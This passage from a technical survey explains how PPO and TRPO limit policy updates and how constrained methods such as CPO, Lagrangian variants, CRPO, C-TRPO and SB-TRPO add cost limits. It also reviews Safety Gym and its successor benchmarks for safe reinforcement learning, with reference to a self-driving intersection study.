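Wang and colleagues proved that a sample's probability ratio can move further out of range even after clipping has removed that sample's gradient. This happens, for a small enough step, when the gradient of the whole batch points the same way as the gradient the sample would have had without clipping. They checked a million samples and found this condition in 25 to 45 per cent, depending on the task. With a clip range of 0.2, the largest ratios exceeded 4 on almost all their tasks.

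Even a ratio that stays in range does not limit the KL divergence, because the ratio measures only the change in probability of the action the car took. Suppose the old policy holds speed with probability 0.5 and brakes or accelerates with probability 0.25 each, and the car held speed. A new policy could keep that probability at 0.5 but brake with probability 0.001 and accelerate with probability 0.499. The ratio for the recorded action is then exactly 1, but the divergence is about 1.2, and it grows without limit as the probability of braking approaches zero. *Entropy Ratio Clipping as a Soft Global Constraint for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies this drift in the probabilities of unsampled actions as a weakness of clipping. If the ratio stays in range for every possible action in a state, the divergence in that state is at most $-\log(1-\kappa)$, where $\kappa$ is the clip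 range, according to a lemma in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026). For a clip range of 0.2, this bound is 0.22, which is 22 times the usual TRPO limit, and PPO does not enforce the condition it depends on.

These examples are worst cases. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Policy Optimization*, object that the unbounded example rests on a single data point, whereas a real batch contains many actions from similar states. The total variation divergence, another measure of policy change, equals half the average distance of the ratio from 1, so ratios that stayed near 1 across a large batch would mean a small change. Tan, Toledo and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization*, agree that clipping defines no formal trust region, but note that a different theory, mirror learning, gives the clipped objective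 its own guarantee, like TRPO's, that return improves monotonically.

PPO can limit policy change better in practice than its theory suggests. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) tracked the largest ratio and the average KL divergence while training a simulated humanoid. PPO's ratios repeatedly left the clip range, but with well-tuned settings its average divergence stayed comparable to TRPO's. They attribute this largely to the optimiser. All ratios equal 1 at the start of each update, so no clipping applies and the first step is an ordinary policy gradient step. Its size depends on the learning rate and the surrogate's gradient, so too high a learning rate can move the policy far from the old one before clipping has any effect.

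Many implementations therefore add early stopping. The pseudocode in *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)*, from the documentation of the robot-learning library skrl, estimates the divergence on each minibatch as the average of $(w_t - 1) - \log w_t$ and stops the update if it exceeds a threshold. Over the old policy's actions, $w_t - 1$ averages zero and $-\log w_t$ averages to the KL divergence. No term is negative, so the estimate is never negative. In the go-or-wait example, a threshold of 0.02 would end the update when the probability of going reached about 0.29 instead of 0.36.

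Early stopping ends an update but does not reverse the step that crossed the threshold. The test also averages over states, so, as with TRPO, it could miss a large policy change in rare situations such as encounters with cyclists. Theoretical work still increasingly treats early stopping as part of the algorithm. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) assumes a KL budget at every gradient step, since a small divergence keeps most ratios near 1 and the reused data relevant.

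### How much of PPO's lead came from the code

In the 2017 experiments, PPO beat TRPO on almost every robot task, and readers generally credited clipping. Engstrom and colleagues examined the standard code in 2020 and found nine changes to the training procedure that the PPO paper barely mentioned or omitted. For example, the code rescaled and clipped the rewards, normalised the observations, lowered the learning rate during training and gave the networks special initial weights. None of these depends on clipping the ratio, so TRPO could use most of them too.

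The experiments covered PPO and TRPO, each with and without these additions. Each average comes from at least 80 trained agents.

| Final reward | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the additions | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the additions | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

The original comparison set PPO with the code changes against TRPO without them, which gives PPO a lead of 501 points on Walker2d, 470 on Hopper and 220 on Humanoid. Adding the changes to TRPO closes about half the gap on Walker2d and 90 per cent of it on Hopper, and puts TRPO ahead on Humanoid. When neither algorithm has the changes, PPO trails by 56 points on Walker2d and leads by about 90 to 100 on Hopper and Humanoid.

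Engstrom and colleagues conclude that the code-level choices mattered more than the choice of algorithm. Their results support this, although the algorithm also had some effect. With the code-level additions, TRPO scored 224 points higher than PPO on Humanoid, a gap far larger than the statistical uncertainty. TRPO also had a tuning advantage, because the researchers searched for its best set of additions but used the standard set for PPO.

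Engstrom and colleagues also removed clipping from PPO, kept the code-level additions and retuned the settings. This version scored 2,867, 2,371 and 831, better on every task than PPO with clipping but without the additions. The result seems to contradict the 2017 score of −0.39 for unclipped training, probably in large part because the learning rates differed. The retuned version used rates five to seven and a half times smaller than standard PPO's, whereas the 2017 test left the other settings unchanged. Smaller steps can evidently achieve much of what clipping does, but they require more tuning.

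In a driving study, the names "PPO" and "TRPO" do not fully specify a baseline. Reward scaling and reward clipping matter especially. Engstrom and colleagues' PPO code clipped each rescaled reward to between −10 and 10. If a driving study did the same and clipping reduced a 100-point collision penalty, the car would train with a smaller penalty than the one in the published reward function.

### Replacements for clipping

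Later work mostly tries to restore the corrective gradient that clipping removes. Wang and colleagues reversed the slope of the objective outside the permitted region, so that a policy that had gone too far received a push back, and used the KL divergence to decide where that region ends. Xie and colleagues' Simple Policy Optimization (SPO) replaces the clipped term with a smooth penalty:

$$w_t\hat{A}_t - \frac{|\hat{A}_t|}{2\kappa}(w_t - 1)^2$$

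For an advantage of +2 and a clip range of 0.2, this expression peaks at a ratio of 1.2. At a ratio of 1.3 its slope is −1, so gradient ascent moves the ratio back towards 1.2, whereas PPO's gradient would be zero.

On six simulated robot tasks with a three-layer policy network, PPO had higher returns on three and SPO on the other three. With seven layers, PPO's return fell on every task, and SPO had the higher return on all six. In the worst batch for these deeper networks, PPO's average ratio differed from 1 by between 113 and 4,019, while SPO's stayed within 0.2 of 1. Clipping therefore seems adequate for some small networks but unreliable for deep ones. The intersection study used hidden layers of only 128 units, and Lian and colleagues kept the clipped objective in their own method.

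Most of the 2026 work concerns language models, which developers train with PPO and its relatives after initial training on text. Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, applied SPO's penalty to models learning to solve mathematics problems. Training with clipping became unstable at around eight passes over the same data and collapsed by 16 in most configurations. The penalty kept training stable for longer, but test accuracy was about the same as with clipping.

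Other proposals change how the algorithm measures the distance between policies. *Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) penalises the variance of the ratio, on the grounds that clipping discards useful gradients. *BandPO* (2026) keeps clipping but derives the permitted interval for each action from a divergence limit and the action's probability. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) combines SPO's smooth penalty with a limit on divergence. All of these methods address the stability of updates, but none limits the cost of the policy's actions.

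### PPO and TRPO as driving baselines

OmniSafe's *Proximal Policy Optimization*, part of the documentation for the library Lian and colleagues used to build their method, describes PPO as a simple implementation of TRPO. The two algorithms share a goal but use each batch differently. Lian and colleagues trained for 4 million steps in batches of 200,000, or 20 batches. If TRPO used the same batches and made one update from each, it updated its policy only 20 times. PPO with, say, ten epochs and minibatches of 1,000 would make 2,000 small updates per batch, or 40,000 in all. Some of the difference between the two baselines could therefore reflect how far each had progressed when training stopped.

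PPO also has more interacting settings than TRPO. Tan and colleagues tuned 11 of them for their baseline, trying 600 combinations per task with four agents each. Rescaling each finished update still improved results by 5 to 10 per cent on two of three groups of tasks, but not on the third. TRPO relies mainly on its KL limit, which also needs tuning. In Engstrom and colleagues' search, the best values for plain TRPO ranged from 0.04 to 0.13. Lian and colleagues list the reward weights and batch size but no clip range, number of epochs or KL limit, so the gap between their two baselines' collision rates may depend partly on settings they do not report.

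TRPO and PPO differ less in the computation they need than their reputations suggest, at least for small networks. Engstrom and colleagues ran TRPO with ten conjugate gradient steps on a tenth of the data, which takes about as much computation as one further pass over the batch, plus the line search. Their PPO made ten full passes. PPO's advantage is that it needs only standard gradient code, works on minibatches and extends to large or shared networks. In CARLA, the simulator probably takes most of the time, since 4 million steps at 20 a second amount to about 56 hours of driving.

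Despite these differences, only the reward discourages collisions under either algorithm. In the go-or-wait example, suppose that each PPO update stops once the gradient is zero for every sample. The probability of going then rises from 0.20 to 0.36, 0.49, 0.59, 0.71 and 0.85 over five updates, and the collision probability reaches 8.5 per cent. TRPO needed 11 updates to reach 8.9 per cent. With further training, both reach the same policy, which always goes and collides in 10 per cent of episodes.

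## How constrained methods extend the two algorithms

Constrained methods keep most of TRPO and PPO and add an estimate of cost. A second critic learns to predict future cost, and generalised advantage estimation turns its errors into a cost advantage $A_C$. An action with a positive cost advantage leads to more cost than the policy's average behaviour in the same state. The methods differ mainly in how they weigh the cost advantage against the reward advantage $A_R$.

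### CPO: a cost limit inside the trust region

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, adds one condition to TRPO's update:

$$\max_{\pi}\; L_{\pi_k}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L^{C}_{\pi_k}(\pi) \le d, \qquad \mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_k \,\|\, \pi)\big] \le \delta$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the current policy and $d$ is the cost limit. $L^C$ is TRPO's surrogate with cost in place of reward. It equals the current expected cost $J_C(\pi_k)$ plus the change estimated from the cost advantages. Its weakness, like that of the original, is that it ignores how a new policy changes the situations the car meets.

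CPO solves the problem approximately, in TRPO's way. It replaces both surrogates with straight-line approximations and the divergence with a quadratic one:

$$\max_{\Delta\theta}\; g^{\mathsf T}\Delta\theta \quad \text{subject to} \quad c + b^{\mathsf T}\Delta\theta \le 0, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\mathsf T} F\, \Delta\theta \le \delta$$

The vector $b$ is the gradient of the cost surrogate, and $c = J_C(\pi_k) - d$ is the amount by which the current policy exceeds the limit. No step inside the trust region can change the predicted cost by more than $r = \sqrt{2\delta\, b^{\mathsf T}F^{-1}b}$, so the update depends on how $c$ compares with $r$:

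- If the cost is more than $r$ below the limit, no permitted step can reach the limit. The cost condition drops out and CPO takes TRPO's step.
- If the cost is within $r$ of the limit on either side, some permitted steps satisfy the condition and others may not. CPO takes TRPO's step if it qualifies. Otherwise it moves along $F^{-1}(g - \nu b)$, where $\nu$ is a Lagrange multiplier that it calculates afresh for this update.
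- If the cost is more than $r$ above the limit, no permitted step satisfies the condition. CPO then ignores the reward and takes a recovery step, $\Delta\theta = -\sqrt{2\delta/(b^{\mathsf T}F^{-1}b)}\;F^{-1}b$, which lowers the predicted cost as far as the trust region allows.

A backtracking line search then shortens the step if it breaks either condition on the recorded data.

In the go-or-wait example, if a collision has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.05, $r$ is about 0.007 near the limit, or 0.7 percentage points of collision probability. Starting from a 20 per cent chance of going, CPO makes the same first four updates as TRPO and reaches 46 per cent, with a collision probability of 4.6 per cent. TRPO's fifth update would raise the collision probability to 5.3 per cent. CPO shortens that update and stops at 5.0 per cent, where the car goes half the time and the expected return is 70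 points, compared with the 80 that TRPO eventually reaches.

If the car's policy starts with random parameters, it will probably collide far more often than the limit allows at first. CPO may therefore begin with several recovery steps in a row, while TRPO is already training the policy to reach the destination.

### How far CPO can overshoot

The theory that limits how much return a TRPO update can lose also limits how much cost a CPO update can add. If the problem has a solution and CPO finds it exactly, then

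$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\epsilon_C$ is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's expected cost advantage. With the settings in Achiam and colleagues' experiments, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.995$, the last term is about $5{,}600\,\epsilon_C$. Their running-in-a-circle tasks had cost limits of 5 and 10, so even an $\epsilon_C$ of 0.01 would permit an excess of 56. The bound therefore gives a user almost no practical assurance.

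CPO performed much better in experiments than the bound guarantees. In the two simplest tasks, the cost settled almost exactly at the limit. To allow for approximation error, Achiam and colleagues added a safety margin in most tasks. A small network predicted the probability of entering an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps, and CPO counted that probability as extra cost, so the cost could rise before a violation occurred. With $\lambda = 1$ in the cost advantages, CPO overestimated the cost gradient for the more complex robots and took unsafe steps, so most runs with those robots used $\lambda = 0.5$.

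Milosevic and colleagues report that CPO tends to oscillate around the limit and overshoot it, because the cost advantages are noisy and the constraint has no effect until the policy is already close to the limit. The constraint therefore doesn't slow the policy's approach, and an estimation error can then push it over the limit.

The recovery step can also prevent CPO from learning the best policy. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) describes a task with a cost limit of zero in which the agent first decides whether to proceed. If it does, it chooses between a safe action that earns the reward and another that risks a cost. The best policy is to proceed and then act safely. But if CPO starts from a policy that sometimes takes the risky action, it can never make proceeding more likely, because that would also raise the chance of incurring a cost. A car trained this way might learn to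 stay out of an intersection instead of crossing it carefully.

### The Lagrangian methods

PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian leave the parent's update rule alone and change the advantage that goes into it. They start from a problem with two variables, which Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, state in terms of action values. For whole episodes it reads

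$$\min_{\nu \ge 0}\; \max_{\pi}\; J(\pi) - \nu\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

The multiplier $\nu$ sets how much each unit of cost lowers the objective. (Most papers write it as $\lambda$, but here $\lambda$ is the parameter of generalised advantage estimation.) If a policy exceeds the cost limit, raising $\nu$ worsens the objective without bound, so only policies within the limit can be solutions.

Training alternates between the two variables. For the policy, common implementations run an ordinary PPO or TRPO update with the combined advantage

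$$\hat{A} = \frac{\hat{A}_R - \nu \hat{A}_C}{1 + \nu}$$

For the multiplier, they compare the measured cost with the limit:

$$\nu \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \nu + \alpha\,(J_C(\pi_k) - d)\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is a learning rate. Dividing by $1 + \nu$ turns the combined advantage into a weighted average of $\hat{A}_R$ and $-\hat{A}_C$, so it does not grow with the multiplier. In TRPO the division has no effect on the full step, whose length does not depend on the size of the gradient. In PPO it keeps a large $\nu$ from inflating the policy's gradient.

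In the example, going instead of waiting adds 20 points to the expected return and 0.1 to the expected cost, so the two balance at $\nu = 200$. Each update makes going more likely when $\nu$ is below 200 and less likely when it is above. Suppose TRPO-Lagrangian starts with a 60 per cent chance of going and a multiplier of 180. The cost limit is again 0.05, and $\alpha$ is 1,500, which is large because the cost is a small probability and the returns are in tens of points. In each update, the algorithm measures the cost, adjusts the multiplier and then changes the policy.

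| Update | Measured collision rate | New multiplier | New probability of going |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0% | 195 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 6.7% | 220 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 6.0% | 235 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 5.3% | 240 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 4.6% | 234 | 0.39 |
| 6 | 3.9% | 217 | 0.32 |
| 7 | 3.2% | 190 | 0.39 |

In the first update, the collision rate is above the limit and the multiplier rises, but not enough to stop the policy becoming more dangerous. The second update takes the multiplier past 200, and the policy starts to become safer. After the third, the collision rate is down to 5.3 per cent, which is still above the limit, so the multiplier keeps rising. It peaks in the fourth update, just as the collision rate drops below the limit. The multiplier takes three more updates to fall back under 200, while the car becomes needlessly cautious. The collision rate then climbs past the limit again, and the swings continue.

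The lag comes from the update rule, which makes the multiplier a running total of past excesses. The multiplier therefore reflects how long and how badly the policy has broken the limit, and only indirectly how large a penalty the policy needs now. This example exaggerates the swings because a car with a single yes-or-no decision cannot respond partially to a penalty. A policy network that handles many situations will usually respond more gradually, though real training also adds noise to the measured cost.

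Achiam and colleagues compared CPO with a Lagrangian version of TRPO and found the multiplier's learning rate hard to choose. A low rate enforces the limit too weakly, and a high one makes the policy overreact to violations. Of the two values they tried, the higher worked better. In the two tasks with the simplest robot, starting the multiplier at 1,000 instead of 0 kept the robot within the limit but could greatly reduce its return. In another task, a four-legged robot stayed roughly within its limit until it learned to run, at around the 350th update. The cost then spiked because the multiplier needed to enforce the limit had risen faster than the algorithm could adjust. CPO avoids this delay because it has no stored multiplier.

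A later variant, the PID Lagrangian method, uses a technique from control engineering. It sets the multiplier from the running total, the current excess, and how fast the cost is changing. Milosevic and colleagues credit it with smaller swings and faster convergence to a policy within the limit.

### CUP and CRPO

Constrained update projection (CUP) handles reward and cost in separate steps of each update. As *CSPO* (2026) describes it, CUP first finds an intermediate policy that maximises the reward advantage minus a KL penalty, much like the adaptive-penalty version of PPO. It then projects this policy onto the set that meets the cost limit by looking for a nearby policy in that set. *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (2022), which introduced the method, derives surrogates for both steps based on generalised advantage estimation. CUP uses only first-order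 gradients, so it avoids the Fisher matrix calculations that CPO inherits from TRPO. However, it does not fully avoid the problems of a multiplier. Milosevic and colleagues class its practical version with the methods that rely on Lagrangian-style optimisation, which they found earned high rewards but broke their limits more during training.

Constraint-rectified policy optimisation (CRPO), introduced by Xu et al. (2020), does not use a multiplier. It measures the cost before each update, then takes an ordinary step to raise the reward if the cost is within the limit plus a small tolerance, or to lower the cost if it is not. Either step can come from TRPO or PPO. With TRPO steps and no tolerance, the car in the example would alternate between collision rates of 4.6 and 5.3 per cent, a much narrower range than in the Lagrangian trace. Xu et al. prove that with natural policy gradient steps,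 and under further assumptions, both the shortfall in return and the excess cost shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ updates. They also compared CRPO with a Lagrangian method on two small control tasks, balancing a pole and swinging a jointed arm, using TRPO as the optimiser for both methods and ten runs of each. CRPO held the costs almost exactly at their limits. The Lagrangian method eventually met the limits but enforced them unevenly and earned less reward, even with its best-tuned learning rate.

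### Two recent descendants of TRPO

Constrained TRPO (C-TRPO), the method that Milosevic and colleagues proposed in 2024, makes a policy near the cost limit count as far away. Let $m$ be the current margin below the limit, and $\Delta$ the cost increase that the surrogate predicts for a candidate policy. With a logarithmic barrier, the distance that must stay below $\delta$ becomes

$$D = D_{\mathrm{KL}} + \beta\left[-\log\left(1 - \frac{\Delta}{m}\right) - \frac{\Delta}{m}\right]$$

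The bracket is close to zero for small changes and grows to infinity as $\Delta$ approaches $m$. With $\beta = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, one update can use up at most about 13 per cent of the remaining margin, however small the KL divergence. The policy therefore slows down as it nears the limit, whereas CPO changes course only when a step would cross it. As $\beta$ goes to zero, C-TRPO's update approaches CPO's. (The experiments used a different barrier function, which stays finite up to the limit but still excludes every policy predicted to exceed it.)

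Because the costs are estimates, a policy can still end up over the limit. C-TRPO then takes recovery steps like CPO's, but continues until the cost has fallen to 80 per cent of the limit, which stops it from hovering at the boundary. Milosevic and colleagues tested it against nine other constrained methods on eight simulated robot tasks, with five runs per task. At the end of training, C-TRPO's average cost was within the limit and its return was close to the best, while CPO and CUP were above the limit. TRPO-Lagrangian also finished within the limit but accumulated more excess cost during training, which matters less for a car trained in simulation.

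Safety-biased TRPO (SB-TRPO) is designed for a cost limit of zero. Wagner and colleagues argue that a positive limit is wrong for catastrophic events, because no rate of such events is acceptable. With a zero limit, the multiplier in older Lagrangian methods can only rise or stay the same, because the measured cost is never below zero. The combined advantage therefore drifts towards pure cost avoidance. CPO and C-TRPO, which are also older, spend much of their training in recovery under this limit.

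At every update, SB-TRPO requires a fixed fraction, normally 75 per cent, of the largest cost reduction available inside the trust region, and uses the remaining freedom to raise the reward. It has no separate recovery phase. It computes one TRPO step for reward and another for cost, then takes a weighted average of the two, with just enough weight on the cost step to achieve the required reduction. Suppose the cost step would lower the predicted collision rate by 2 percentage points and the reward step would raise it by 1. The required reduction is 75 per cent of 2, or 1.5 points, so the update consists of five-sixths of the cost step and one-sixth of the reward step. Setting the fraction to 100 per cent gives CPO's behaviour.

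Wagner and colleagues trained each method five times on seven tasks from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark suite, with the cost limit set to zero. In one of the hardest tasks, a small simulated car had to reach a series of goals without touching hazards. The table gives the share of episodes with no safety violation and the average reward, counting any episode with a violation as zero.

| Method | Episodes without a violation | Reward from safe episodes |
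|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 66% | 1.4 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 45% | 1.2 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 75% | 0.23 |
| CPO | 82% | −0.73 |
| C-TRPO | 89% | −1.9 |
| CUP | 15% | 0.93 |

CPO and C-TRPO were the safest but did not accomplish the task. SB-TRPO was moderately safe and earned the highest reward of these six, but a third of its episodes still included a violation, far from the goal of zero violations that motivated it. On an easier task, in which a one-legged robot had to hop without breaking a speed limit, CPO did as well as SB-TRPO. The comparison also somewhat favours SB-TRPO, since the other methods were designed mainly for positive limits. However, raising the limit to 15 made them less safe without much gain in reward on the easier tasks. SB-TRPO cannot aim for an arbitrary positive limit, such as collisions in at most 5 per cent of episodes.

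### What a matched pair can isolate

Each of these methods reduces to its parent algorithm when the constraint is inactive. With the multiplier fixed at 0, PPO-Lagrangian's combined advantage is $\hat{A}_R$, and the algorithm is PPO. It still trains a cost critic, but this does not affect the policy as long as the two use separate networks. The same holds for TRPO-Lagrangian and TRPO. If the cost always stays far enough below the limit, CPO takes the same step as TRPO at every update, except that its line search also checks the cost.

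This makes it possible to measure a constraint's effect. In the go-or-wait example, TRPO ends with a return of 80 points and a collision rate of 10 per cent, and CPO with 70 points and 5 per cent. Everything else is identical, so the constraint accounts for both differences. PPO can be compared with PPO-Lagrangian, and TRPO with TRPO-Lagrangian, in the same way. A gap between PPO and CPO could come from either the constraint or the change of optimiser, since PPO can take thousands of small steps per batch where CPO takes one large one.

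A difference in results between a constrained method and its unconstrained parent can be attributed to the constraint only if the rest of the setup matches. Both methods need the same reward, because a study that removes the collision penalty when it introduces the cost limit changes two things at once. They also need the same policy network and the same amount of simulated driving, although each policy collects its own data. Small choices in the code have to match as well, since Engstrom and colleagues found that these could affect results more than the choice between PPO and TRPO. Researchers can test for hidden differences by running the Lagrangian code with the multiplier held at 0, which should reproduce the parent's results within the variation between runs.

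Equal tuning is the hardest condition to meet. A Lagrangian method has settings that its parent algorithm lacks, namely the cost limit and the multiplier's learning rate and starting value. If researchers tune these but leave the baseline at its defaults, some of the apparent effect of the constraint comes from the tuning. Achiam and colleagues came close to a fair comparison by using the same parameters and the same kind of trust region update for CPO, the Lagrangian method and TRPO. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* benchmark page likewise compares PPO, TRPO and their constrained versions in one code base, with the same number of training steps.

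Comparing even a well-matched pair measures the effect of only one limit. If the limit is so loose that the unconstrained policy already respects it, the two methods should perform alike, and the comparison can't be used to judge how well the constraint works. Achiam and colleagues included TRPO partly to confirm that the best unconstrained behaviour broke the limit. If the limit is unattainable, the multiplier keeps rising until the reward has little influence on the policy, and the constrained car may never cross.

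## Safety Gym and the two algorithms as reference points

Before 2019, papers on safe reinforcement learning used different tasks and evaluation procedures, which made their methods hard to compare. To standardise both, Ray, Achiam and Amodei built Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robot tasks, and described it in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They tested five algorithms on it: TRPO, PPO, their Lagrangian versions and CPO. They included plain TRPO and PPO to show that a robot that learned to do its task well would not avoid hazards as a side effect.

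Ray and colleagues expected more training to move into the real world, because simulators reproduce human behaviour poorly. OpenAI's 2019 release announcement, *Safety Gym*, gives the example of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having any. The Safety Gym evaluation therefore counts unsafe events during training as well as afterwards.

### Eighteen environments

The suite combines three robots, three tasks and two levels of difficulty. Point turns and moves on a flat surface, Car has two independently driven wheels, and Doggo walks on four legs. The three tasks are reaching a goal position, pressing a highlighted button and pushing a box to a goal. Hazards include danger areas on the ground, fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. Level 2 has denser hazards than level 1. Nine more environments, at level 0, have no hazards and help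 researchers check whether an algorithm can learn the task at all.

The simulator rearranges the layout at the start of every episode, so a robot cannot succeed by memorising a route. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps, and a new goal appears whenever the robot completes a task. The reward depends only on progress on the task. The cost is 1 for each step in which the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. The constrained algorithms had a limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode.

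This cost counts unsafe steps, and an unsafe step does not end the episode, so the total is not a collision rate. A robot that spends 40 steps crossing a danger area has a cost of 40 from one mistake, whereas a car in the intersection study can collide only once per episode.

### Scores relative to PPO

Ray and colleagues measure the final policy's average return, $J$, and its average cost per episode, $J_C$. They also measure the cost rate, $\rho$, which is the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps. With a limit of 25 per episode and episodes of 1,000 steps, a cost rate of 0.025 means that the average cost of a training episode was exactly at the limit.

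They rank any policy that breaks the limit below every policy that respects it, however high its return. TRPO and PPO therefore come last wherever they are unsafe, and serve as reference points more than as competitors. Returns and costs also differ greatly between tasks, so Ray and colleagues divide each score by the result of an unconstrained PPO run on the same task before averaging:

$$\bar J = \frac{J}{J^{\text{PPO}}}, \qquad \bar M = \frac{\max(0,\; J_C - d)}{\max(10^{-6},\; J_C^{\text{PPO}} - d)}, \qquad \bar\rho = \frac{\rho}{\rho^{\text{PPO}}}$$

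where $d$ is the cost limit and $\bar M$ is the normalised violation.

In OmniSafe's current benchmark, for example, PPO finished the level 1 task in which Car has to reach goals with a return of 33.41 and a cost of 58.06, while CPO finished with 25.52 and 43.32. CPO's normalised return is 25.52/33.41, or 0.76, and its normalised violation is (43.32 − 25)/(58.06 − 25), or 0.55. The violation is lower than the 75 per cent ratio of CPO's total cost to PPO's because the formula counts only the excess over the limit of 25.

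Because the violation cannot be negative, a very cautious run does not offset a dangerous one. A method whose cost fluctuates around the limit therefore gets a score slightly above zero, which Ray and colleagues accept as noise. The formula also works only if PPO exceeds the limit. If PPO finished with a cost of 20, the denominator would be one millionth, and a method with a cost of 26 would score a million.

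The cost measures have weaknesses. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a training run with large swings in cost can have the same cost rate as a steady run, which is clearly preferable. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that total cost treats one long violation like several brief ones. In their example, two paths have similar total costs, but the longest unbroken sequence of unsafe steps is eight on one and three on the other. They propose measuring the longest such sequence as a share of the episode.

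### What the first benchmark found

Each algorithm trained for 10 million steps with Point and Car and 100 million with Doggo, with three random seeds per environment. All used networks of the same size. The table gives the averages over the 18 environments.

| Algorithm | Normalised return | Normalised violation | Normalised cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
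| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The unconstrained algorithms earned high returns by behaving unsafely, as Ray and colleagues had intended to show. The Lagrangian methods removed nearly all of the excess cost but kept only a quarter to a third of PPO's return. Their cost rates were still about a quarter of PPO's, partly because such methods have to experience unsafe events to learn about them.

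TRPO and PPO perform similarly on average, but their results differ with individual robots. With Point, TRPO earned 44 per cent more return than PPO and exceeded the cost limit by about the same amount. With Doggo, TRPO earned 31 per cent less return, and its excess cost was 51 per cent higher. If a driving study finds one of the two algorithms safer, the difference may therefore be due to the study's own task and settings.

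The baselines also help explain the Doggo results. With this robot, PPO-Lagrangian's normalised return was 0.00 and TRPO-Lagrangian's was 0.05. TRPO and PPO both learned to walk and earned high returns, so the difficulty lay in learning to walk safely rather than in controlling the robot at all.

CPO did worse than Ray and colleagues expected. It exceeded the limit in almost every environment, which contradicted the 2017 results of Achiam, who co-wrote both papers. Ray and colleagues attribute this to approximation errors in CPO's updates, and infer that the new tasks were harder than the earlier ones. They also tested a slightly different method, because they left out the network that predicted unsafe states in the 2017 version. They tuned every algorithm by hand and warn against taking the results as the best each could achieve.

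### The successors

In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt Safety Gym after the software connecting it to its physics simulator stopped receiving updates. They added robots and tasks, including several in which a robot earns reward for running but incurs a cost when it exceeds a speed limit. They also published SafePO, a library of 16 algorithms.

Return was still divided by PPO's return, but cost was divided by the limit instead of by the amount by which PPO exceeded it. A cost score of 1 now means that a policy is exactly at the limit, which is easier to interpret. On the 26 single-robot tasks reported, PPO's cost was between 1.3 and 38 times the limit, so none of the tasks was trivially safe. On the six speed-limit tasks, PPO-Lagrangian reduced cost by 98 per cent and return by 45 per cent compared with PPO.

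On five of the 26 tasks, however, at least one constrained method earned more than PPO. The most extreme case was the task in which Point pushes a box, where a constrained method called RCPO earned 5.3 times PPO's return and stayed within the limit. Every policy that a constrained method may use is also available to PPO, so PPO's best policy would earn at least as much. PPO must therefore have stopped at a poor policy on these tasks, and its return there does not show how much a robot could earn by ignoring safety.

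OmniSafe also keeps TRPO and PPO as base algorithms. Its benchmark trains every algorithm for 10 million steps with a cost limit of 25. The table shows two level 1 tasks for the Car robot.

| Algorithm | Goal: return | Goal: cost | Button: return | Button: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 33.4 | 58.1 | 17.5 | 374.0 |
| TRPO | 36.6 | 55.6 | 22.0 | 343.2 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 13.3 | 21.7 | 0.3 | 55.5 |
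| TRPO-Lagrangian | 27.0 | 26.8 | −0.4 | 37.5 |
| CPO | 25.5 | 43.3 | 0.8 | 37.9 |

On the goal task, TRPO-Lagrangian's return was about a quarter lower than TRPO's, and its cost was half as high, which put it close to the limit. PPO-Lagrangian's average cost was below the limit, but its standard deviation was 32, so the cost must have been well above the limit in some evaluations. On the button task, the constrained methods earned almost no return and still exceeded the limit. Their costs were about a tenth to a seventh of the baselines', so they would look successful if the table left out the returns.

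Some later studies leave out the unconstrained baseline. Wagner and colleagues, for example, compared SB-TRPO only with other constrained methods. Their results show which method better balanced reward and safety, but not how much reward the robots gave up by avoiding hazards.

### What makes a baseline fair

Ray and colleagues compare two safe policies only if both have trained for the same number of steps, and they judge return and cost together. But policies trained for the same number of steps may not have made equal progress, because the number of updates depends on batch size. The Safety Gym batches of 30,000 steps allow about 330 TRPO updates with Point or Car, while the batch size in the intersection study would allow 20 over the same number of steps.

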